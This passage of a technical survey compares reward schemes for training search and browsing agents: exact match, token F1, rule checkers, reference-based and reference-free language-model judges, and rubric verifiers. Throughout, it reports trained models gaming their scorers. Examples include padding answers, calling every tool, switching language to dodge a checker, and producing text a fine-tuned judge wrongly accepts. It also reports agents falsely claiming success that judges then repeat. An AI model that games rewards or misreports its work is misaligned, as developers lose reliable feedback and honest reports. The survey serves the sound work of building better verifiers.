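Jayadas and colleagues ran a more careful test on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which also searched 2018 Wikipedia. They trained it on MuSiQue using GRPO with five attempts per question, and ran each setup with three random seeds. At the best checkpoint from the first 180 steps, the average exact-match score across seven datasets was 0.271 after training on exact match, 0.305 after training on token F1, and 0.307 after training on token F1 with a minimum reward of 0.1 for any well-formed answer. The untrained model scored 0.092.

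Exact match came last with all three seeds, which would happen by chance one time in 27. However, the researchers picked the best checkpoints using the same test questions, and only one of the three gaps is clearly larger than the noise this adds. Exact match may also learn more slowly. With the seed that trained longest, to about 310 steps, it reached 0.318, ahead of F1 with the minimum reward (0.309) but behind plain F1 (0.352).

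A shortage of mixed groups could explain the slow start. Early in training, a little under 5% of attempts matched exactly. If every question were equally hard, all five attempts would fail about 79% of the time (0.953⁵), and the model would learn nothing from them. Token F1 still gives those failures different scores based on their overlap with the reference. Jayadas and colleagues propose this mechanism but did not record the spread of rewards within groups, so they couldn't test it directly.

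On the datasets that need several steps of reasoning, the exact-match agent left 22.8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 12.7% for plain F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the minimum reward. Among finished attempts with two searches, the exact-match agent was the most accurate, at 0.386 against 0.378 and 0.341. In both this experiment and *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, the reward that did worse overall produced an agent that failed to answer more often, but whose answers were not much worse. The share of attempts that end in an answer is therefore worth tracking separately from the reward.

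Rewarding well-formed answers has its own risk. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent that received a small bonus for correct formatting whether or not its answer was right. Its format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated with no clear trend. Giving the bonus only for correct answers fixed this, but it also makes wrong and missing answers score the same again, which is the condition that allowed the other agent to stop answering.

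### Correct answers that rules reject

The largest count of wrongly rejected answers comes from mathematics. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each of more than 250,000 problems four times. A widely used rule-based checker rejected about 226,000 of the answers. Two language models reviewed the rejected answers and agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. People checked 200 of those and disagreed with the models on only one.

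The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, not the false-negative rate. If nearly all the answers the checker accepted were right, the false-negative rate over the approximately one million attempts would be roughly 10%.

Differences in wording were the most common cause. For one problem, the reference was "any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting differences, such as missing spaces, came second, and notation differences, such as writing the interval (−∞, −5) for k < −5, came third. Some cases are debatable. When the reference is 1.27%, for example, 1.3% is correct only if the question allows rounding.

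Rules probably reject a larger share of correct answers from browsing agents than in mathematics, because browsing answers are often names and phrases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scorer errors, reports that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Rules can also reject acceptable numerical answers outside mathematics. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a chemistry agent that reported 92% of numerical results to within 1% of the stored value, but only 57% exactly as stored. An exact comparison would reject about 38% of the results that were within 1%.

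*TinyV* addresses this problem by keeping the rule and adding a small language model. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check whether an answer agrees with the reference. They run it only when the rule rejects an answer, which adds about 6% to training time.

| Test set, Qwen2.5-7B | Rule alone | Rule and small model |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% |
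| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% |

Almost all of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard for rules to check. They also chose training problems on which the rule had made mistakes. The gain could be smaller on ordinary problems.

The small model can turn a 0 into a 1 but never the reverse. It can therefore remove false negatives, but it can't remove the rule's false positives and may add more. Suppose a rule rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones. The small model rescues 90% of the correct answers that the rule rejects, but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. If a browsing agent is right in 50 of 1,000 attempts, the effect is:

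| | Correct answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 40 of 50 | 9.5 of 950 | 0.79 |
| Rule and small model | 49 of 50 | 56.5 of 950 | 0.92 |

J improves, but more than half of the rewards now go to wrong answers. Whether this happens in practice depends on the small model's false-positive rate, which Gupta and Joshi note is missing from the *TinyV* results.

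Other studies found similar or smaller benefits. Gupta and Joshi report that another combination of a rule and a model added 2.3 points in mathematics but increased training time by 25.7%. The verifier xVerify classified answers far more accurately than a rule-based checker, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

*SearchArt* uses the same arrangement for browsing agents. Its rules check for an exact match, equal numbers or equal sets, and a match scores 1. If the rules are inconclusive, for example because an entity has two names or the answer is in another language, a judge gives a score between 0 and 1.

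### Whether agents can exploit a string rule

Rules remain attractive despite these errors. A judge can cost hundreds of dollars per training run, while a string comparison is practically free. String comparison also gives the same answer the same score every time. Because it compares only the final answer with the reference, an agent can't get a different answer accepted by arguing for it.

Some researchers consider exact match impossible to exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite PRIME, a method for training reasoning models, whose developers call exact match unhackable. This is close to true when the match is strict and the reference answer is sound. The agent has to produce the stored text, so it loses the reward if it lists candidates or adds explanations. It could still earn the reward by guessing the answer or finding a leaked copy.

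*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early experiments with exact match, the search agent wrote very long answers to raise the chance of including the right one. The rule used in those experiments was probably closer to cover exact match, because a strict comparison would give such answers 0. The *R1-Searcher* team saw the same behaviour with cover exact match, where the agent wrote long answers that contained the reference along with irrelevant text.

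Sun and colleagues switched to token F1, whose precision term penalises extra words. In *One Policy Is Enough*, the chemistry agent learned to call every tool when the reward measured recall but not precision. Its F1 for choosing tools was 32.82, compared with 95.38 when the reward included precision.

Token F1 gives long lists of answers low scores but still rewards short ones, much as the reward in *A²Search* does. If an agent is considering k equally likely answers, each as long as the reference and sharing no words with the others, listing all of them scores 2/(k + 1), while picking one scores 1/k on average. With three candidates, that is 0.5 against 0.33. Commas between the candidates don't lower the score, because normalisation removes them. The evidence that agents learn to do this under token F1 is weak. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, answers were about 18% longer under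 F1 than under exact match early in training, too small a difference to suggest that long lists were common.

Other weaknesses come from what the code checks. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker for numbers that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. They also describe a logic benchmark whose checker tests only the predicted labels, although the task is to find a general rule that explains them. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels without finding a rule.

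A model can also learn to avoid a scorer's false negatives. In one experiment in the survey, a checker rejected correct answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. Exact match similarly rewards a browsing agent for giving a bare name, since a correct answer with a useful date or qualification would score 0.

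## Scoring with a language model that sees the reference answer

One of Wan and colleagues' test questions is who makes the decisions in an autocracy. The reference answer is "one person", and their agent answered "Autocrat". The token F1 is 0 because the two answers share no words, but a language model can easily match them by meaning.

### From final answer to verdict

Scoring an attempt takes four steps:

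1. Code extracts the agent's final answer, as it does for string rules. If there is none, Wan and colleagues give a reward of 0 without calling the judge.
2. Code puts the question, the reference answer or answers, and the agent's answer into a fixed prompt. The judge doesn't see the agent's searches or reasoning.
3. The judge replies with a verdict, sometimes after a short explanation.
4. Code finds the verdict in the reply and turns it into a number, usually 1 or 0.

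The prompt can be very short. A minimal one for the lighthouse example might be:

> The question was which museum has the original lens from Carrow Light. The reference answer is "Dunmouth Maritime Museum". The agent answered "Maritime Museum, Dunmouth". Do the two answers agree? Reply yes or no.

This leaves the judge without a rule for hedged answers, half-complete lists or rounded numbers, so it may grade them inconsistently. Longer prompts state how to grade such cases. The best known comes from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) prints it in full and calls it the de facto standard. The prompt is a page long and is mostly worked examples about the names of Barack Obama's children. The judge must reply with a single letter: A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted.

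Wan and colleagues' prompt has twelve rules and no worked examples. The judge must give a brief rationale and mark the answer correct or incorrect, with no partial credit. The table shows how both sets of rules apply to the question about the lens.

| Answer | Wan and colleagues | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime Museum, Dunmouth | Correct | Correct |
| Dunmouth Maritime Museum, which opened in 1950 | Correct | Correct |
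| Probably Dunmouth Maritime Museum, but I'm not sure | Incorrect | Correct |
| Dunmouth Maritime Museum or Stane Maritime Museum | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| I don't know | Incorrect | Not attempted |

With both prompts, an agent can no longer raise its score by listing candidates, as it could under token F1. The judge also ignores extra details unless they contradict the reference, so the opening date passes whether or not it is true.

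Wan and colleagues' rules withhold the reward for a correct answer if the agent also expresses doubt, which gives the agent a reason to sound certain. SimpleQA's rules allow doubt as long as the response includes the full answer and nothing contradicts it. SimpleQA's rules are also looser about some numbers. If the reference is "120k", the prompt accepts any number that rounds to it, such as 115k or 124k.

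SimpleQA's third verdict lets a developer score giving up differently from being wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, no attempt earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −0.5. If the agent's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 0.5(1 − p) on average, which is above 0 only when p is more than one third. This discourages guessing, but on hard training questions the agent is usually right less than a third of the time, so it might learn to stop answering. Wan and colleagues give 0 for both a wrong answer and no attempt. Zhang and colleagues do the same with VSearcher, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. Before reinforcement learning, they also used a judge to select the 1,308 successful attempts that their agent first learned to imitate.

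Some correct answers are hard for a judge to accept under any prompt. "The museum in the old cannery at Dunmouth" is right, but nothing in the prompt connects the museum with a cannery. Judges therefore need some outside knowledge to recognise other names for the same thing, even though they are supposed to rely on the reference for what is true.

### Training with a judge instead of word overlap

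Wan and colleagues compared the two rewards on a browsing agent that searches the live web. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, once with token F1 as the reward and once with verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, an inexpensive Google model. They kept everything else the same and ran each version three times. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, then graded the agents' answers to 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks.

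The agents trained with the judge did much better, though Wan and colleagues show this gain only as learning curves and don't give a number for it. Their best agent scored 71.07, up from 61.40 for the agent trained on F1, but it also had a different training algorithm and new training data, and it was allowed to recover from its own errors during testing. Allowing recovery raised the score from 69.86 to 71.07. The judge, the algorithm and the data together account for the other 8.5 points or so, and the judge's share must be smaller than that because the algorithm and the data also helped.

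A few of the answers on which F1 failed suggest where the gain came from:

| Question | Reference | Agent's answer | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the river? | 1472 km | 1,472 kilometres | 0 |
| Why no Soviet medals in 1984? | their nations boycotted games | Boycott | 0 |
| When was the director born? | June 16, 1911 | June 16, 1909 | 0.67 |
| Who illustrated the Oz book? | Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | 0.67 |

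A judge should easily handle the first three. The fourth is harder because Wan and colleagues count "Laurel" as a wrong name, but instruct the judge in their prompt to allow minor typos. Under SimpleQA's prompt, a misspelt name is acceptable if it is clearly the same person.

The judge was compared only with F1, so we don't know how it would do against exact match. The F1 reward also lacked the penalties for not searching or not answering that made F1 training more stable in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, so some of the judge's advantage could come from weaknesses in plain F1 that a small penalty would fix. Wan and colleagues tested a bonus for ending with an answer, but they added it to the judge's reward and not to F1, so their test doesn't show whether this is the case.

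Cheap judges matter because training needs so many verdicts. Wan and colleagues collect 512 attempts per step, so a run of 320 steps could need about 164,000 verdicts. Flash-Lite costs a fifth as much as the model that graded the tests. The researchers also trained with GPT-5-Nano as the judge, an OpenAI model that costs half as much as Flash-Lite for input and the same for output, and saw no clear difference in the results.

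### When a related model grades the tests

The judges used in training and testing are both Gemini 2.5 models. If they share a weakness, such as accepting answers that are close but wrong, training could teach the agent to exploit it, and the test score would rise without the answers improving. The agents trained on F1 would not have had this advantage on the test.

The two models certainly judge alike. They agreed on 1,148 of 1,176 answers, or 97.62%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

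κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each model accepts 70% of answers, the two would agree by chance 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Kappa is then (0.976 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Wan and colleagues checked all 28 disagreements by hand. Flash-Lite was wrong in 15 and Flash in the other 13, so the cheaper judge was almost as accurate as the more expensive one on these cases. Most of the errors were rejections of correct answers (11 of Flash-Lite's 15 and all 13 of Flash's). But the mistakes that matter for this objection are the ones both models make, and those don't show up as disagreements.

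The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen verdicts from the test judge by hand and found strong agreement. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. A judge with a 3% error rate would still get all 100 right about 5% of the time. The researchers also describe this check as part of evaluating the agent trained on F1. An agent trained with a judge might have learned to give answers that fool judges, and a sample of the F1 agent's answers would not reveal that.

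The result with GPT-5-Nano is probably better evidence. If the gain had come from a weakness specific to Gemini models, an agent trained with an OpenAI judge should have scored lower when Gemini graded it, but there was no clear gap. Both companies' models could still share a weakness, though this is less likely for questions with short, definite answers.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

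Lee and colleagues tested what happens when the reference answer contradicts what the judge learned in training. They took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference with a wrong one, using either an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset (a random swap) or a believable mistake written by GPT-5 (a plausible swap). For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, for example, a random swap changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell.

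The researchers also wrote two answers to each question, one that agrees with the original reference and one that agrees with the swapped reference. Each judge saw all four combinations:

| | Answer: Shere Khan | Answer: Bing Russell |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: Shere Khan | Should accept | Should reject |
| Reference: Bing Russell | Should reject | Should accept |

The judge's task is to compare the answer with the reference, even though "Bing Russell" is false. A judge that does this should score equally well on both rows.

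Most of the 13 judges did not. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% after random swaps, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The table breaks down the SciQ results after random swaps. Its last column gives each judge's J, counting agreement with the swapped reference as correct.

| Judge | Accuracy, original references | Accuracy, swapped references | Accepts answers that match the swapped reference | Accepts answers that contradict it | J |
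|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% | 0.91 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% | −0.01 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | −0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% | −0.30 |

GPT-4o's accuracy was near 50% because it rejected almost every answer, not because it guessed at random. It rejected answers that matched the reference for being false, and true answers for not matching it. Qwen-2.5-72B, the model that scores VSearcher's attempts, accepted most of the true answers even though they contradicted the reference, so its J is negative and its rewards favour answers that disagree with the reference.

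Several results suggest that the judge's own knowledge causes this drop in accuracy. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, the drop almost disappeared. The drop was larger when the swapped reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. They also read 50 of GPT-4o's explanations from cases where asking it to reason first had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

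Telling the judge to follow the reference helps somewhat. With GPT-4o on SciQ, this instruction cut the drop when references were randomly swapped from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Worked examples with swapped references made almost no difference, and asking the judge to reason first increased the drop to 66.2 points. With another published prompt, the drop was 74.3 points. Wan and colleagues' prompt tells the judge not to work out the answer itself, which may also help somewhat.

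Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't solve the problem. Their results support this for model size, but GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B did far better than the ordinary version. Training a model to reason seems to help, although asking GPT-4o to reason did not. Developers who use small or older judges to save money have more reason for concern than those who use a recent reasoning model.

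In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found a milder form of the problem without swapping references. They compared GPT-4o's verdicts on 50 answers with people's verdicts. Some of the answers were based on passages containing false claims. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people, and 0.90 between the people. One question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference was "Yes". The answer was also yes, but it included the passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. This verdict broke the grading instructions, though a developer might well prefer it.

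### References newer than the judge

A judge's knowledge ends at its training cutoff, but a browsing agent can look up more recent events. Suppose a lens moves to a new museum after the cutoff, and the reference names the new museum. In four attempts the agent finds the new museum by searching, and in four others it names the old one from memory. With a perfect judge, the first four attempts get an advantage of +0.5 and the others get −0.5.

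If the judge behaved as Qwen-2.5-72B did after random swaps, it would accept the new museum as the answer 47.1% of the time and the old one 76.9%. The average advantage would be −0.15 for searching and +0.15 for answering from memory, so training would teach the agent to stop searching.

That is probably too pessimistic, because a real update is usually believable. After plausible swaps on SciQ, the same judge accepted 97.3% of the answers that matched the reference and 59.2% of those that contradicted it. The average advantages would be +0.19 and −0.19, so training would still favour searching, but less than half as strongly as it should.

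Questions about current facts cause even less trouble. FreshQA sorts its questions by how quickly their answers change, and judges followed the swapped reference more closely when the answer changes quickly. Over the whole dataset, plausible swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.0% to 89.6% and Qwen-2.5-72B's from 95.5% to 93.5%. The greatest risk is therefore with well-known facts that stayed the same for years and then changed. Training questions for browsing agents are often about obscure topics, where a judge has little knowledge that could contradict the reference. However, Lee and colleagues used invented references, so how judges treat real updates is still untested.

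A judge that overrules the reference answer can also correct a faulty one, but a developer cannot rely on this because the judge will overrule a correctly updated reference for the same reason.

*SearchArt* checks for an exact match with the reference answer before calling the judge, a safeguard that takes little compute. An agent that submits the new museum's name exactly as stored then gets the reward, even if the judge's training data would have led it to reject the answer. This check doesn't prevent the judge from rewarding an answer that names the old museum.

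### What mathematics adds

The most detailed study of using a rule followed by a judge is in mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 answers to problems from four training datasets and had GPT-4o label each answer by comparing it with the reference. On 1,000 of these answers, GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.93.

A scorer's precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts, or 1 minus the false-negative rate. In tests, three widely used rule-based checkers had a precision above 99%, but their recall averaged only 86%. They can fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or 0.5π with 90° in a geometry problem. Recall was lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers, so rules may reject a larger share of correct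 answers as training improves the model.

Next, the researchers gave small language models only the answers that a rule had not accepted. On problems from DeepscaleR, the dataset they later used for training, a general model with 1.5 billion parameters had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.50. If 100 of 1,000 rejected answers were correct, the model would accept 50 of them, along with about 21 of the 900 wrong ones. The model is a weak judge, but the rule had already accepted most of the correct answers, and the two together kept overall precision above 98%.

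Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of three rewards. The table gives the second and third judges' average precision and recall on rejected answers from all four datasets. It also gives the average score of each trained model's best checkpoint on six mathematics tests.

| Reward | Judge's precision | Judge's recall | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | – | – | 55.0 |
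| Rule, then a general 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Rule, then the same model fine-tuned as a judge | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

The general model produced the 2.3-point gain mentioned earlier, with 25.7% more training time. The gain was 5.1 points on the competition problems of AIME 2024, but only 0.3 on OlympiadBench. On general science questions, where the rule recognised just 47% of correct answers, a combined scorer improved the result by 3.6 points. Browsing answers are more like these science answers, so a judge may help more in browsing than in mathematics.

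Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on the fixed set of answers but worse as a reward. During training, its rewards kept rising, but GPT-4o's verdicts on the same attempts did not rise to match. Gupta and Joshi report that the two diverged at around step 450. The model being trained had learned to produce text that the judge wrongly accepted, which a later section covers. The score of 55.6 comes from the best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect the full harm.

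A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how easily it can be exploited, because the models that wrote those answers weren't trained against it. A mistake the judge rarely makes hardly affects its measured accuracy, but training can make the answers that trigger that mistake the most common kind. The same could happen with a browsing agent, though the agent has less room to exploit a judge that sees only a short final answer than one that reads a whole response.

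### Judges trained for the job

Several teams have trained small models just to compare answers with references. One of the best documented is xVerify (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which reads the question, the reference and the full response, including any reasoning. It then has to find the final answer among all the candidates the response mentions and decide whether that answer is equivalent to the reference.

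The training data came from 15 language models answering questions from 17 datasets. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o label every response twice, with two different prompts. People then checked every response in the test sets, but in the training set they checked only the harder mathematics problems and responses whose two labels differed. The researchers also varied the data by rewriting answers in equivalent forms, renumbering multiple-choice options and rephrasing the sentence that states the answer. The final training set had 43,204 examples.

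The resulting models range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all are more than 95% accurate, including on datasets outside their training data. The smallest beat every other method tested except GPT-4o, and a 3-billion-parameter model also beat GPT-4o.

As a reward, however, xVerify brought only the 0.8-point gain mentioned earlier, over the rule-based checker Math-Verify. There are several likely reasons.

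- **The model adapts to the rule.** Gupta and Joshi report that models learn to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for. The rule then rejects fewer correct answers, which leaves less for a better judge to rescue. xVerify's test data contains many formats from many models, but a single model in training soon settles on a few.
- **Many corrected verdicts change little.** If the rule accepts six correct answers out of eight and a better judge accepts seven, both rewards still favour correct answers. The correction matters most when the rule would otherwise have rejected every correct answer in the group.
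- **Some of the judge's skill goes unused.** Finding the answer in a long response is difficult, but training prompts usually tell the model to mark it. Wan and colleagues' agent, for instance, has to submit its answer with no explanation.

A judge still has to be reasonably accurate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the trained model worse than when it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A general-purpose judge won't always reach that level in mathematics. In another study they survey, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on the MATH-500 benchmark, for a J of 0.50. A rule accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, for a J of 0.90.

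Those figures differ greatly from the 97.62% agreement between the two Gemini judges, partly because the tasks differ. Deciding whether two formulas are equal can require mathematical work that matching two names for the same museum usually doesn't. For short factual answers, a cheap general-purpose judge may be accurate enough that training a special one would improve scoring little.

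## Scoring tasks that have no reference answer

Yang and colleagues asked their browsing agent to find the cheapest black sofa with a leather finish, at least three seats and a rating of at least four stars, and add it to a shopping cart. As with other shopping tasks on live websites, no stored answer would stay correct for long.

Success at a booking task is also open to interpretation. If the restaurant is full, the best result may be to say so. If the user asked for a table through the booking site Resy and the agent used OpenTable, someone has to decide whether that counts. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that most users would accept the other booking site, or a price of $5.95 rounded to $6, but not a warranty they never requested. Open research has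 an even wider range of acceptable answers, since two good reports on the same question may share few sentences or sources.

A judge without a reference therefore has to work out what success would look like, as well as whether the agent achieved it.

### What the judge sees

In OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues' training system, the judge receives the task, the agent's final response, three recent screenshots and a history of the agent's actions. The history includes short messages from the browser about what each action did. The judge explains its reasoning and ends with "SUCCESS" or "NOT SUCCESS". Code converts this verdict to 1 or 0, checking for "NOT SUCCESS" first because that phrase also contains "SUCCESS".

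In one example, the task is to find the five-star dentist closest to zip code 98011. The agent types "dentist" into a health website, filters the results by rating and names a dentist 0.2 miles away. The response looks fine by itself, but the judge rejects the attempt because the history shows that the agent never entered the zip code, and the screenshots show that the site was searching around Quincy, a different town in Washington State.

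Each input helps with some errors and makes others more likely:

| Input | Error it helps prevent | Error it can invite |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Accepting a good result for a different request | Adding requirements, or relaxing real ones, where the wording is vague |
| Final response | Accepting an attempt that found the information but never reported it | Believing a false claim of success |
| Actions | Overlooking a wrong search term or a filter the agent never applied | Rewarding a sensible procedure that ended in a wrong choice |
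| Agent's reasoning | Misreading the purpose of an action | Repeating the agent's own mistake |
| Screenshots | Accepting a claim that the page contradicts | Missing evidence on earlier pages, or losing it among too many images |

Leaving out an input keeps it from misleading the judge, but also keeps the judge from using it. WebJudge, a judge for the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, does not see the agent's final response, so a false claim there can't mislead it, but it also can't tell whether the agent reported what it found. The judge for another benchmark, WebVoyager, sees the response and up to 30 screenshots but no action history.

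The agent's reasoning can be especially misleading to a judge. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second item in the first row but wrote that this was the right one, and the judge, which had no screenshot, agreed. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and accepted the attempt. The history in OpenWebRL lists only the agent's actions and the browser's messages, which may reduce this risk.

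In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much each of a judge's inputs matters. Their judges normally read the last five screenshots and the text of every action and its reasoning. Removing all of this text lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. The drop in accuracy was several times larger on web tasks, where the last few screenshots often don't show what the agent typed earlier. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, so it helps on average. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by only two or three points, with no trend.

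Screenshots may contain useful evidence that the judges use poorly. On hard cases, the judges were worst at catching failures that depend on reading the screen. Giving a judge more information doesn't always help. Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the final screenshot, the final page's accessibility tree (a text outline of its elements), or both. Of the attempts it judged successful, 64.5% actually were when it saw the screenshot alone, 61.5% when it saw the tree alone and 62.1% when it saw both.

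### Judges and hand-written rules against expert labels

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 attempts by four language models at 351 tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts in web agents labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, using the screenshots, actions and reasoning. A second expert also labelled a subset of the attempts, and the two experts agreed 89.3% of the time. The researchers then used these labels to test 12 judges and the benchmarks' own rules, which were hand-written for each task.

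The paper reports precision and recall, and no judge had a precision above 70%. A precision of 70% means that 30% of the attempts the judge accepted were failures, whereas the false-positive rate is the share of all failures that the judge accepted. About 27% of the 1,302 attempts were successful, and the estimates of the false-positive rate and J in the last two columns of the table are based on this share.

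| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Estimated false-positive rate | Estimated J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, with accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 14% | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 19% | 0.71 |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge design | 52.5% | 82.4% | 28% | 0.54 |

The rules rarely accept a failure but reject 44% of successes. For example, one task asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine, and the rule accepts only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gives the name in a full sentence fails. The judges accept more failures but reject fewer successes, and the better ones have a higher J than the rules. But precision falls as tasks get harder. If only 5% of attempts succeeded and GPT-4o's two error rates stayed the same, about a quarter of the attempts it accepted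 would be successful.

The rules' errors also change how the agents rank. On WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, the experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. The rules gave them 25.6% and 29.5%, which reverses the order. The GPT-4o judge also reversed the order, overestimating the rates at 50.0% and 52.6%.

Some of the judge's mistakes come from missing one word of the task. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart but never paid, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

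Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that the experts had labelled successful and judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. When people disagree this often about success, a judge's error rate depends partly on whose labels the researchers use.

### Breaking a task into criteria

Instead of asking for one verdict, a developer can give the judge a rubric and combine its scores for the criteria as a weighted average:

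score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here wᵢ is the number of points available for criterion i, and sᵢ is the share of those points that the agent earned. In a worked example from Rosset and colleagues, the user wants to know the cost of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, leaving on November 24 and returning on November 27. If there are no such flights, the agent should say so.

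| Criterion | Points earned |
|---|---|
| Search for the flights on AirAsia's site | 2 of 2 |
| Find out whether both flights exist | 7 of 7 |
| Report the price of a window seat, if they do | 1 of 4 |

The score is 10/13, or 0.77. The last criterion is conditional, so if the flights hadn't existed, the judge would have dropped its points from both the numerator and the denominator. An agent that correctly reported that the flights didn't exist would then have scored 9/9. Without the condition, the same perfect attempt would have scored 9/13.

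Language models usually write the rubrics, and they tend to add requirements that aren't in the task. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket prices, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 of 9 points, which counted as a failure. Without those three criteria, it scored 5 of 6, which counted as a success. Rosset and colleagues also found that a model wrote easier criteria if it had seen the agent's attempt, so they generate the rubric from the task alone.

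Overlapping criteria can also penalize an agent twice for one mistake. In one task, an agent had to identify which singer from two boy bands had the longest last name, then report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. If the criteria for identity and net worth both required the right singer, the agent would lose points on both. Rosset and colleagues' judge takes the points off once and then checks whether the agent correctly reported the net worth of the singer it had chosen.

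*WebGym* (2026) describes training tasks with model-generated rubrics. Each rubric has one or more groups of facts, and in the published example an attempt has to pass every group. The task in that example is to find which food groups the Whole30 diet eliminates and why it eliminates each one. The agent listed the foods but gave only general reasons. A judge given only the task description accepted the answer, but when given the rubric, it rejected the answer for lacking a reason for each food group. A human reviewer also rejected it.

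*WebGym* reports that generated rubrics are sometimes too strict and that this makes training slightly less efficient, but it gives no measurement. One way this could happen is that an attempt must pass every group in the rubric, so each group adds a chance of wrongful rejection. For example, the task of finding a highly rated mover in Honolulu has four groups. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the groups that an agent has satisfied, and the errors are independent, it rejects about 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% of correct attempts. Under a weighted average, these attempts would lose only some of their points.

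Training with strict rubrics still raised the success rate of *WebGym*'s 8-billion-parameter agent from 26.2% to 42.9% on websites it had not seen.

### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues built their rubrics into a judge called the Universal Verifier. The most basic of its four design principles is that rubric criteria should be specific and not overlap. They attribute about half of the judge's improvement in agreement with people to better rubrics.

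They also score process and outcome separately. The process score is the rubric's weighted average and measures how well the agent carried out the task. The outcome score is 1 if the user got what they wanted and 0 if not. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because of a login page can get full marks for process and 0 for outcome. The agent that chose Timberlake could also score well on process, even though its answer is wrong.

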